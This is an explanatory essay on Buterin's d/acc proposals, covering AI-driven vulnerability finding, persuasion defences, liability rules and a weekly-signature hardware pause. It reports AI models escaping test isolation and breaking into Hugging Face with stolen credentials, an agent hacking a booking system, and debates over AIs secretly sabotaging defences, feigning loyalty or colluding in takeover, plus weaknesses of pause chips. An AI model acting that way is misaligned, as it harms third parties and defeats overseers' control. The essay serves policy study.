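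These are Anthropic's own numbers, and outsiders have questioned them. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that the company withheld details and expected people to trust it. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 of them since early September. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it isn't neutral either. Its figures conflict with Anthropic's, but by either count most reported flaws remained open.

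But some of the backlog is harmless. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of findings as serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% of them that way. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security flaws. Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck attributes to Anthropic.

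Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Google's investigators found a server on which AI agents were doing this without human involvement, according to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Help Net Security, 2026). The agents compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, worked out what the patch had fixed, then wrote and launched an attack on sites that had not yet installed it. Google also counted 22 "zero-day" exploits, which use a flaw before a fix exists, in August 2026, against an average of eight a month in 2025. One month may be a fluke, but the count should fall, not rise, if the advantage is shifting quickly towards defence.

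Large software companies are at least fixing flaws faster than before. Microsoft released over 1,400 security fixes in October and nearly 1,100 in November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Attackers were known to be exploiting only one of the November flaws. Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, now lets paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish reviewing them, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). This shortens the time between finding a flaw and fixing it, but a patch that hasn't been fully reviewed may break something.

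None of this refutes Buterin's claim about the eventual state of cybersecurity, because he was describing software that AI has checked before release, and decades of older code are still in use. Mozilla's experience suggests that he is right when one organisation finds the flaw, owns the code and can send the fix directly to users. But AI has so far sped up finding flaws much more than fixing them where different people do these jobs.

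### Persuasion and the loyal assistant

A superhumanly persuasive AI might not need weapons, because it could convince people that they face no threat and that anyone who builds defences is a criminal. Buterin thinks this would be harder if people got their information from many separate communities instead of one giant platform, so that no single campaign could reach everyone. He thinks it would also help if each person had an AI that was loyal to them and ran on their own device.

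Such an assistant would read messages and web pages alongside its user and point out tricks. Buterin's example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone and checks links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours. Running the assistant locally matters because a company that hosts it on its own servers can read the user's messages or change whose interests it serves. The user would still face a superintelligent persuader, but would have help from an analyst nearly as capable.

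The analyst doesn't have to match the persuader at everything. Checking that a payment address belongs to a known fraudster is much easier than inventing the fraud. A long argument about which AI project deserves a government's trust is harder to check, because the error may lie in a step that the weaker system can't follow. Researchers who have AIs debate each other in front of a human judge call this problem "obfuscated arguments". Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who took part in the LessWrong discussion, cited it as a reason to doubt that people could tell which of several powerful AIs was lying.

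Buterin doesn't expect everyone to have a personal analyst within a few years. He argues that if everything important happens within one election cycle, it may be enough to protect the politicians, officials and programmers who make the decisions, many of whom already consult several AIs. Kokotajlo asked where these people would get an analyst they could trust. In his scenario, nobody has learned to make an AI loyal to anyone. OpenBrain's systems only appear loyal, and its Chinese rival has taken the same shortcuts. Officials who consulted several of these systems would be getting advice from AIs that all aim to keep them calm.

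This objection defeats the plan if the plan requires a superintelligent AI to be loyal. It is weaker against modest tools. Like a spam filter, a program that flags fraudulent links can be useful without deep loyalty, and people can test it against known frauds.

### Who would build the defences?

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, extended Kokotajlo's point to every kind of defence. In *AI 2027* all the best AIs belong to one coalition, so people would depend on their attackers to invent the air filters and secure software. The AIs could fail to develop any device that stood in the way of a takeover, or supply a version that didn't work. Another commenter in Kokotajlo's discussion, who posts as Viliam, imagined an AI that designs a deadly virus and then sells a filter that stops every virus except that one.

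Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how fast AI might advance, thought people could catch this kind of sabotage. OpenBrain's staff could ask their AI for its 50 best ideas for protective technology and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the staff would have reason to suspect the AI was holding back and could train it to stop. Davidson admitted that the company probably wouldn't go to so much trouble.

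Kokotajlo replied that an AI could fund plenty of impressive defensive projects and neglect only those that would stop it. Employees would disagree about whether this was treachery or an ordinary difference over priorities, he argued, and would never agree to shut the AI down. He compared them with members of the public who would like OpenAI to limit its own power but can't show that its inaction is sinister. Finnveden answered that a company's staff have far more leverage over their own AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded that the situation would be different if the whole company distrusted the AI, but he expected its leaders to trust it.

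Davidson's test would work best on today's AIs, while human experts can still recognise a good idea that an AI has withheld. It gets weaker as the AI's best ideas go beyond what the experts would have thought of. Companies would therefore have to start on protective technology before they have any clear reason to distrust the systems that help them build it.

Competition between developers could also make defence workable. Buterin agrees that defence is unrealistic if one developer gets very far ahead, so he wants AI capabilities to spread widely and opposes the idea that a well-meaning company should win the race and then protect everyone. He doesn't think this justifies speeding up the most advanced systems just because they are open source. Kokotajlo agreed with him that hostility to open source had become riskier and that a single dominant AI isn't the only possible outcome.

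They disagree about how many competitors would remain. Kokotajlo expects the leading companies to absorb or crush their rivals as their AIs improve. He thinks a trustworthy AI six months behind would probably lose, and he would feel better if several companies were within three months of one another. Even then, the extra work of making an AI trustworthy might delay a company by more than three months.

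A six-month gap seemed fine to Davidson because it takes years to build large amounts of physical infrastructure. If an AI has to build factories and robot armies, a slower rival would have time to notice and respond, and people would have time to install filters. But an AI might finish within the six months if it only needs to hack a few systems or win over a few leaders.

Having several developers would not be enough if all of their AIs had bad aims. Finnveden suggested that such AIs might overthrow humanity together and divide the gains, and Demski noted that companies train their models on similar data with similar methods, so the models may share faults. Davidson replied that any one of the AIs could gain by betraying the others to humans. People have courts and contracts that make their promises believable, but an AI that plans to break every law has little to offer a fellow conspirator.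 Finnveden doubted that people would offer an AI enough to tempt it, or could judge which one was telling the truth. I think Davidson's argument is a reason to keep developers separate, but doing so is a poor substitute for having at least one AI that people have good reason to trust.

### Time and installation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for over two decades, joined the discussion without having read Buterin's essay. He complained that people don't build defences in advance, even when they could. Some users had developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, and he asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk them out of these delusions. He added that even after Covid, governments had neither shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous nor invested heavily in preventing the next pandemic.

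Anthropic's decision to let defenders use Mythos Preview first is a partial counterexample, since it came before attackers had a comparable tool. But the head start was short, and Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that many companies would soon have equally capable models. The head start also depended on one company being ahead and choosing its partners. Yudkowsky's complaint is stronger in biology, because filters and monitors have to be in millions of buildings before an outbreak, and building owners gain little from them in an ordinary year.

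Two policy papers from 2025 rely less on defence than Buterin does. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter one another from racing for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, and that they keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls for governments to build the means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. Both proposals would restrain the attacker, whereas Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves".

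Kokotajlo thinks whether to rely on defence should depend on the case. Societies catch murderers because they can't give everyone body armour, and he sees superintelligence as a similar case. He wants countries to coordinate on its development, and thinks this could work even if attack generally beats defence.

Buterin is closer to this position than his metaphor suggests. He wrote that superintelligence would be less risky if it arrived in ten years rather than three, and less risky still in thirty, because people would have longer to prepare. He added that the least intrusive and most robust way to slow down risky AI would probably involve a treaty on the most advanced hardware.

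## Why defence alone was not enough: short timelines and liability

*d/acc* restates the objection to Buterin's 2023 essay that he found most compelling, which came from AI safety researchers. The objection is that people could spend the time building defences if strong AI were half a century away, but AGI may be only three years away, with superintelligence three years after that. On that timeline, people would also have to slow the dangerous work, through regulations that "may make powerful people upset".

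Even if every defence on Buterin's list would work, they could arrive too late. If air filters take ten years to reach most buildings and a weapon arrives in six, the filters will come too late for many of them.

Buterin did not adopt the forecast, writing that superintelligence might take five years or fifty. But he agreed to consider what regulation he would support in the "least convenient world", where his own position is hardest to defend. In that world, AI is very dangerous and may be only five years away.

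The worry has grown since. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) cites an Anthropic co-founder who thinks AI could be improving itself without human involvement as soon as 2027. Rodriguez doubts that companies will hold back voluntarily, because a company that waits loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026, but according to Rodriguez, it later released GPT-6 Astra even though its testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. *Crypto Bubble Check* (Frances, 2026) quotes Buterin as writing in November 2026 that "we need all the time we can get to better harden the world".

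### Why Buterin distrusts most AI rules

Buterin's example of a flawed rule is SB-1047, a 2024 California bill. It would have required developers to test their most powerful models before release, and made them liable for harm if they took too little care. It covered models that cost over $100 million to train, and existing models adapted ("fine-tuned") for over $10 million. Many critics called it a threat to open source, but Buterin disagreed because even Meta's Llama 3 probably fell below the threshold.

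His own complaint was that the bill was too closely tailored to the AI of its day. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a state-of-the-art model, for about $6 million, roughly a seventeenth of the bill's threshold. The figure leaves out DeepSeek's earlier research, but so would a threshold based on the cost of training. Newer models such as OpenAI's o1 also do more of their computing when they answer a question, so a rule based only on training costs misses part of what makes them capable.

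His other reason for caution is the military exemption, which he expects to cover companies that work closely with the armed forces too.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB-1047, and a related bill, SB 53, followed in 2025, according to Lawfare. The liability clause in SB-1047 had drawn some of the fiercest opposition. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen's firm, called the bill the worst of the AI bills because of that clause, according to Fortune (2024). Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* compared it to a hypothetical 1984 law making computer manufacturers responsible for any major harm someone did with a computer, and argued that the industry would be worse today under such a law. The comparison is strongest against a rule that makes developers pay for all harm, whereas Buterin describes the bill as making them pay only when they had been careless.

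### Who should pay

Buterin dropped the thresholds but kept liability, which lets people who suffer damage sue whoever the law holds responsible. Courts examine the harm after it happens, so lawmakers don't have to guess which kinds of model will be dangerous or what they will cost to train. Buterin notes that libertarian-leaning economists often favour liability for this reason. He admits that liability does not restrain militaries and others who are in practice above the law.

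Buterin would prefer to place liability on users first, because a user decides exactly what the AI does, while a developer may have little idea how a model will be used. Users who had to pay for damage would want AI that keeps checking what they intend. Buterin calls such tools "mecha suits for the human mind" and thinks they are much less likely to go rogue than AI that pursues its own course. Placing liability close to the point of use also gives companies less reason to keep their code secret, demand identity documents or refuse service to whole regions, which they might do if they were liable for what every customer did.

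Some users are too poor to pay for a disaster they cause, and some are anonymous. Buterin thinks people exaggerate this problem, since the average customer of an AI company has money and would demand a product that won't get them sued. But he accepts that someone with the resources to prevent a disaster must have a reason to do so. He therefore also considers liability for deployers, who offer AI to users as a service, and developers, who build it.

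Buterin justifies this as a "tax" on control. A company may build something it doesn't control, but if it keeps control, "20% of the control has to be used for our purposes". The 20% is a figure of speech. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and shut the model down, so the law can reasonably require it to use some of that power to protect others.

A developer could avoid the tax by publishing the model and giving up control. Buterin replies that the most powerful models will probably be closed anyway, and that if they are open, deployer liability will do little good but also little harm. This may understate the risk, because a heavy tax could push a developer to publish a model that nobody can recall.

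Buterin's most unusual suggestion is to hold the owners or operators of equipment liable if an AI takes it over, for example by hacking, and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Everyone who runs a data centre or a biology laboratory would then have a financial reason to secure it. The rule would indirectly fund the defences that d/acc wants, without a government choosing which ones to build. But Buterin does not want liability everywhere, because fear of lawsuits can keep small innovators out.

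### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards for the tests and meant to keep them off the internet, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems, and a research model used only internally did most of this. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

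User liability fits this case badly because the harm began in the laboratory, while Buterin's argument for starting with users assumes that harm begins when someone uses a finished product. No customer had asked for anything, so a rule that covers only customers would have made nobody pay and given nobody a reason to take precautions. If "user" includes whoever sets the task, OpenAI would have to pay, and its staff would have had a reason to check the isolation before giving hacking tasks to models with weakened safeguards.

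The rule works more as he intended in a smaller case from Australia, described in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). A man asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Under user liability, the man would owe that person compensation and would presumably choose a more cautious agent next time. JPMorgan already makes customers bear the losses their AI agents cause, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

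Deployer liability has a similar gap, because OpenAI was not offering the research model to anyone. A broader rule covering anyone who runs an AI system would again have made OpenAI pay, and would have rewarded close monitoring, which OpenAI plainly lacked. The models appear to have been loose for about a week before anyone traced the attack to OpenAI, and by then Hugging Face had already gone to the police, according to Mondaq.

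Developer liability fits this case most clearly because OpenAI built the models, chose their safeguards and owned the test environment, so it had all the control that Buterin wants to "tax". The rule's effect would have depended on whether liability was strict or based on negligence. Under strict liability, OpenAI would pay even if it had been careful, whereas under negligence Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.

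There is evidence that OpenAI was negligent. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. The behaviour had appeared more than two months before the break-in, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Both accounts rest on OpenAI's own technical report. Independent researchers at METR and Redwood Research could not check the earlier period because OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). A company that expected to pay for the damage from a break-in would have had a strong reason to investigate in May.

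Owner liability would apply to Hugging Face even though it was the victim. It probably would have owed nothing in July, since Buterin limits the rule to catastrophes. But if the agents had used its servers to shut down hospitals, Hugging Face would have had to compensate the patients, perhaps alongside OpenAI, which would also be liable as an owner because its models first took over OpenAI's own machines. That risk would have encouraged Hugging Face to limit what a thief could access with one stolen credential, though it could hardly have patched a flaw that nobody knew about.

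The rule could seem unfair to victims. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, made a related complaint when it sued OpenAI over the break-in in September. It accused the company of leaving others to bear the harm from its unsafe decisions, and pointed to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to improve their cyber defences (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Owner liability would be easier to defend if owners who paid could recover the money from the developer.

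LASST mainly wants a court order to make OpenAI change its practices. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a larger case on 16 November, claiming that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance and that the company misled people about safety. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled yet.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If 80 of these cases each counted as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, which would hardly change the behaviour of a company that size. A court might count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from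 the alleged misconduct, and that demand, along with an order to change how it tests models, could matter far more than the fines.

### Harms too large to pay for

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a developer could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, and its model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the developer's expected bill is only $100 million. On financial grounds alone, it should spend no more than $100 million a year on prevention, a hundredth of what the risk would justify. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the developer would pay nothing, because nobody would be left to bring or hear a claim.

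One reply is to make developers buy insurance before they train or run powerful models. A developer would then pay the premium up front, even if a later lawsuit would bankrupt it. In the example, compulsory cover of $1 trillion would cost at least $1 billion a year if the insurer judged the risk correctly, ten times what the developer would expect to pay without insurance. The insurer would also want to inspect the developer's safety measures, and could charge less for better ones.

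Insurance works best when losses are common enough to estimate and do not all arrive together. Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026) gives the traditional argument for strict liability, that manufacturers can absorb losses through insurance or spread them across their customers. A worldwide AI disaster would hit most policies at once, and insurers have no past disasters of this kind to base a price on. Insurers have yet to settle even simpler questions. Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026) says they still need to consider whether a break-in by an AI model counts as an ordinary cyber event. If no insurer would sell the cover, making it compulsory would amount to a ban, and insurers rather than legislators would decide which models people could build.

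Courts could also award extra damages for near misses. The Hugging Face break-in did limited damage, but similar agents might one day do far more, and a court could add damages for that risk while the company can still pay them. But judges would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and experts disagree widely about that chance.

Owner liability helps in a different way, by giving many organisations a reason to guard against attacks. No single hospital or laboratory could pay for a global catastrophe either, but each could afford better security. None of these replies addresses developers that expect to win everything if their AI succeeds, or those that don't believe their AI is dangerous.

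### The law in late 2026

Neither Europe nor the United States has a general AI liability regime yet. The European Union withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, and the 2026 incidents have renewed calls for one, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that centrist parties in the European Parliament disagree about bringing the directive back.

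A separate EU directive on defective products is due to apply from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for software and AI systems, even when a hacker exploited the flaw, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). But only individuals can claim, so it would not have helped Hugging Face. It also would not have covered OpenAI's research model, because the company had not put it on the market. Free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt too. The Law Commission of England and Wales has proposed similar rules but doesn't expect to publish its final report until late 2027.

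American plaintiffs mostly rely on older laws. The main federal computer-crime law requires intent, and Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask in *AI Gone Rogue* whether it applies to a company whose AI broke in without instructions. California has barred defendants from arguing in their defence that the AI acted on its own. But Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence, while the industry is still working out what reasonable care means. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

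### Where the pause comes in

Buterin writes that the soft pause is what he "would go for" if he became convinced that the world needed something more "muscular" than liability. That condition applies to building the weekly permit into chips. Actually stopping the chips would also require a critical period, with warning signs that an AI close to superintelligence is starting to risk catastrophic damage. Until then, he argues, having the ability to stop the chips would do developers little harm.

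Buterin doesn't say what evidence would convince him that liability had failed. Waiting for proof would be dangerous, because the clearest proof would be a catastrophe, and by then it would be too late to start installing the chips needed for a pause. A government that took the five-year forecast seriously would have to prepare the hardware pause while courts were still hearing liability cases.

Buterin calls both liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps" with loopholes. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today, and neither measure would be easy to apply to millions of laptops. Both are meant to allow time to develop the defences, which his plan still relies on for long-term protection.

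## How the weekly signatures would work

Buterin describes the mechanism in about a paragraph of *d/acc*. New industrial AI hardware would contain "a trusted hardware chip", a small tamper-resistant module that would need weekly signatures from all three international bodies. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. The signatures would be device-independent, so they would not name a particular machine. The module could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain.

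He gives no message format, timetable or rule for emergencies, so anyone who wants to examine the scheme has to supply them.

### The rule

The simplest thing for the bodies to sign is the number of the week. Suppose everyone counts weeks from an agreed date, and call the current week t. Each body i signs t with its secret key, and the signature is s_i. Manufacturers build the matching public keys, pk_i, into every module, which can then calculate Verify(pk_i, t, s_i). The result is true only if body i signed exactly that number. The rule is:

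A device runs in week t only if Verify(pk_i, t, s_i) is true for i = 1, 2 and 3.

The message would need a label, such as "AI chips, week 100", in case a body used the same key to sign other numbers. A signature made with a common modern method takes 64 bytes, so a week's approval for every AI chip in the world would fit into two text messages. The circuit that checks the signatures can also be very small. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, estimates that it needs roughly 9,000 logic gates, or about 40,000 transistors, on a chip that may have 80 billion.

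### One chip from week 100 to week 105

Shortly before week 100, officials at each body approve the week and publish their signatures. The operator of a commercial data centre downloads the signatures once and copies them to all its machines. Each chip's module runs the three checks, and the chip works until the week ends. The module needs no information about what the chip is calculating and sends nothing back to the bodies. A data centre with no internet connection could still take part, because an employee could bring in the signatures on a memory stick.

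Suppose two bodies sign the number 101 and the third does not. When week 100 ends, the module has only two valid signatures for the new week, so the chip stops. The signatures from week 100 can't be reused because they fail the check for 101.

The chip would stop when its signatures lapse, without anyone sending it a command. Petrie proposes a different licensing scheme but relies on the same principle, which he calls a "deadman's switch". An "off" signal could not reliably reach chips that someone had hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet. An owner who wanted to keep running would also have a reason to block a stop signal, but not an approval, since his machines would stop without it.

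Weekly signatures would delay a pause, because the bodies can't stop a chip partway through a week they have already approved. If they see a danger an hour into the week, the chips will run for almost seven more days. If dangers appear at random moments, the average wait is three and a half days. That is a long time in what Buterin describes as a "fast-paced battle" between people and a runaway AI. Daily signatures would reduce the average wait to twelve hours, but operators would have much less time to repair a broken connection before their chips stopped.

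If the bodies agree to resume in week 105, they sign that number. Operators download the signatures, and all the chips can restart at the same time, without approvals for the weeks they missed. The bodies could not restart a tenth of the machines first and watch what happened, because approval for a week applies to every machine. They could approve one week in ten, which would cut average computing by 90%, but a dangerous AI would still have the full amount available during the approved week.

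### Why approval is all or nothing

The rule does not depend on which device is checking the signatures. If the module in one chip accepts three signatures, the module in every chip with the same public keys will accept them too, and anyone who has the signatures can copy them for free. The bodies in Buterin's proposal could therefore authorize either every chip or none each week, whereas authorities that licensed chips individually could approve any selection of them.

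Petrie's scheme would license chips individually. Each chip would contain thousands of "security blocks", and each block would produce a random number. The authority would sign that number to create a licence that works only once and only for that block. It could therefore refuse licences to a thief or a smuggler, which is one of Petrie's main aims. In his example, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day, would need two billion licences a day. Buterin's three bodies would produce three signatures a week, however many chips there were.

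Buterin doesn't want the signers to be able to choose which laboratories keep running. He fears that a pause enforced by legal orders would gradually gain exemptions, starting with armed forces. Under his scheme, an official who wanted to keep one military laboratory running would have to keep all its rivals running too.

This works only if all chips contain the same public keys. Petrie recommends different keys for different batches of chips, so that a thief who steals one key can't unlock them all. That makes sense in his scheme, but in Buterin's it would let the bodies approve one batch and stop the rest, and a government could then buy its chips from the approved batch.

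### What the publication proof adds

Device independence makes it possible to share the signatures, but it doesn't force anyone who has them to do so. The three bodies could announce a pause but secretly keep signing and give the signatures to one government. That government's chips would run while everyone else's stood idle, and it would have every reason to keep the signatures to itself.

Under an optional part of Buterin's proposal, the module would also require proof that the signatures were on a public blockchain, where anyone could copy them.

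Part of that evidence is easy to supply. To build a block, a computer makes a mathematical fingerprint of each entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one fingerprint remains. To show that the block contains a particular entry, someone needs to provide only the neighbouring fingerprint at each step, or about 20 fingerprints for a block with a million entries. This structure is a Merkle tree, and a16z's *field notes devcon3 ethereum developers conference* give it sole credit for "light clients", programs that can use a blockchain without storing all of it.

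The module would also have to check that the block was genuine, because the favoured government could make up a block on its own computers. This takes more work, because it means checking that the network's members accepted the block, but a zero-knowledge proof can spare the module most of it. DL News describes the same approach inside Ethereum, where one participant checks a batch of transactions and generates a proof that the batch is correct, so the others don't have to repeat the calculations. A data centre's ordinary servers could likewise check the blockchain and give the module a short proof of the result. Zero-knowledge proofs can also keep data secret, but that hardly matters here because the signatures are public.

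With this addition, a device runs in week t only if the three signatures are valid and a proof confirms that the blockchain contains s_1, s_2 and s_3 for week t. Whether the addition would work depends on two details that Buterin doesn't discuss.

First, the proof of publication must cover the signatures themselves, in a form anyone can read. If an encrypted copy or a fingerprint were enough, the favoured government could post that and keep the usable signatures private.

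The basic rule would let the bodies sign the numbers 101 to 200 in a single afternoon. Once those signatures were released, nobody could pause the chips for almost two years. A simple remedy would be to require each week's message to include the fingerprint of a recent blockchain block. Nobody can predict that fingerprint, so the bodies couldn't sign far in advance.

The proof would make the chips depend on the blockchain throughout their lifetime. If the network failed, or changed its rules in a way the modules couldn't follow, chips would stop even though all three bodies had approved them. That is a good reason to treat the proof as optional. Without it, though, the three bodies could grant a secret exemption if they all agreed to.

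### How soft the pause is

Buterin aims to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99%, so the pause can succeed even if some machines escape it. Consumer devices would carry no module. He says that settling for this target avoids "putting spy chips or kill switches in consumer laptops" and forcing harsh measures on small countries.

The cut in the world's compute is c × (1 − r), where c is the share of that compute the modules control and r is the fraction of its normal speed that a stopped chip keeps. If stopped chips do nothing, r is zero, and the modules must control 90 to 99% of all compute to cut it by that much. If they control 95% and stopped chips keep 5% of their speed, the cut is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

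Buterin's range for the cut in compute is 90% to 99%. A 90% cut would leave a runaway AI with ten times as much compute as a 99% cut would.

### The clock

Buterin's rule refers to the current week, but he doesn't explain how a module would determine which week it was. An owner who could hold the module's clock at week 100 could use that week's signatures forever.

In Petrie's design, the chip counts its operations instead of tracking the date. Each valid licence adds to an allowance, each operation subtracts one, and the chip halts when the allowance reaches zero. His earlier *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes a similar compute allowance. He notes there that all AI chips can count clock cycles, and that comparing several clocks on the same chip might reveal tampering.

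Counting doesn't work as well with Buterin's signatures. Suppose each approval allows a week's worth of cycles, and the module accepts only approvals numbered higher than the last one it used. An owner could leave chips in a warehouse after week 50 and collect the published signatures for weeks 51 to 100. If the bodies then stopped signing, those chips could run for 50 weeks on old approvals. Petrie's random numbers prevent this, because nobody can sign a number before the chip has produced it. But they require a separate licence for each machine, which Buterin wants to avoid.

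He therefore needs either a clock that keeps running while the chip is unplugged and that the owner can't alter, or a more elaborate protocol. For example, the owner could post the chip's random number on the blockchain, which requires nobody's permission. The module would then require proof that the blockchain contained both that number and an approval for the week the number was posted. This would show that the approval was fresh, and the three bodies still couldn't choose which machines to approve.

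### Missed weeks and lost keys

Requiring three signatures every week creates a real risk of accidental stops. Suppose each body has a one in 1,000 chance of failing to deliver its signature in any given week, perhaps because of a power cut or a clerical error. Three bodies make 156 deliveries a year, so at least one would fail in about 14% of years, stopping the world's AI chips by mistake roughly once every seven years.

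A grace period would help when a connection breaks, though Buterin doesn't mention one. Petrie recommends that licences stay valid long enough to restore the connection, perhaps several days, and suggests having satellite links or physical delivery ready. But a grace period would also delay a deliberate pause. Three extra days would lengthen the longest wait from seven days to ten.

Lost keys are a more serious problem. Petrie would wire the public keys permanently into the circuit so that nobody could change them. If Buterin's modules did the same and one body lost its secret key, that body could never approve another week, and every chip with a module would stop for good. To guard against this, Petrie would keep several encrypted backups of the secret keys in different places.

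A thief who stole one body's key still couldn't run the chips without the other two signatures. But that body could no longer stop the chips by refusing to sign, because the thief could sign in its place.

The bodies would also need a way to replace a key if it was stolen or if the body holding it dissolved. If all three had to sign the replacement with their existing keys, they couldn't replace a lost one. If two signatures were enough, two bodies could replace the key of a third that was refusing to approve the chips, and the 3-of-3 rule would become 2-of-3 in practice. Manufacturers could build spare public keys for each body into the chips, but this would only help if a key was lost, not if a hostile government had taken over the body and its spares.

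### What a stopped chip may still do

The module needs power during a pause so that it can check the next set of signatures. Buterin doesn't say whether the rest of the chip may save its work first, continue slowly or do nothing. A training run that stopped without warning would lose all progress since its last saved copy, though operators could limit the loss by saving often.

Two papers on chip licensing, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), leave open whether a chip shuts down or continues at much lower capacity when its licence expires.

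Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* for slowing chips down rather than stopping them, because a full stop also disables harmless work and creates a single point of failure. In a simulation of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip, they restricted the L2 cache, a shared memory that holds data close to the processors. Cutting its capacity to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80% while the AI model was processing a prompt, but had almost no effect while it was generating the answer. Making the cache eight times slower to respond reduced performance mainly while the model was generating the answer.

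A module would therefore need both restrictions, and even then the chip might keep about a fifth of its speed. If so, the restrictions would fall short of a 90% cut even if every AI chip in the world had a module. Ma and colleagues found that a few combinations of restrictions reinforce each other, so deeper cuts may be possible, but most overlap and achieve less together than their separate effects would suggest.

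### Hospitals and other vital services

A hospital's scan-reading software may run in the same data centre where a laboratory is trying to train a more powerful AI. If the signatures stop, both stop. The signers cannot exempt the hospital for the same reason they cannot exempt an army, and Buterin offers no solution to this problem.

Slowing every chip equally would do less damage than stopping them all. A hospital could wait longer for each result or switch to a smaller model. It could also keep its most important programs on ordinary processors, which the scheme doesn't cover, although large AI models run poorly on them. Manufacturers could make special chips for hospitals, with their own public keys. That would keep the scanners working but create the kind of exemption Buterin wants to rule out. Banks, power companies and armies would have good reasons to ask for the special chips too.

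A rival proposal handles vital services better. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers called for a "hardwired pause", which two of them explained in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would stop making chips that can train the most advanced models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but can't practically train new ones. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a summary by some of the researchers, says older chips would gradually go out of use. Hospitals could keep using approved models throughout.

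That plan is less suited to the emergency Buterin has in mind. An AI that has already escaped control needs only inference to keep operating, so a ban on training would not stop it. His scheme would halt both training and inference. The hardwired pause also requires someone to decide which models to approve, and that person could favour one company over another, which Buterin's signers could not do.

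### The claimed advantages

Buterin writes that the scheme "checks the boxes" for large benefits at low risk. Some of the advantages he lists follow from the design:

- Exemptions are difficult. The signatures ensure this as long as all chips share the same keys and nobody can hide an approval. A government could still order chips without modules, so the property protects against favouritism by the signers but not by the factory.
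- Developers suffer little before a pause. Downloading a few hundred bytes a week costs them almost nothing, and accidental stops would be the main burden. Buterin relied on this difference between having a switch and using it in December 2025, when the US senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres. According to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* (2025), he replied that policymakers and engineers should build a "pause button" for later rather than slow AI down now.

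Others depend on what governments and the three bodies do:

- The world could slow down when warning signs appear. The module makes this possible, but someone at one of the bodies has to recognise the signs and withhold a signature despite the cost.
- Inspectors could check compliance at random. They could do so only where governments let them into the data centres.
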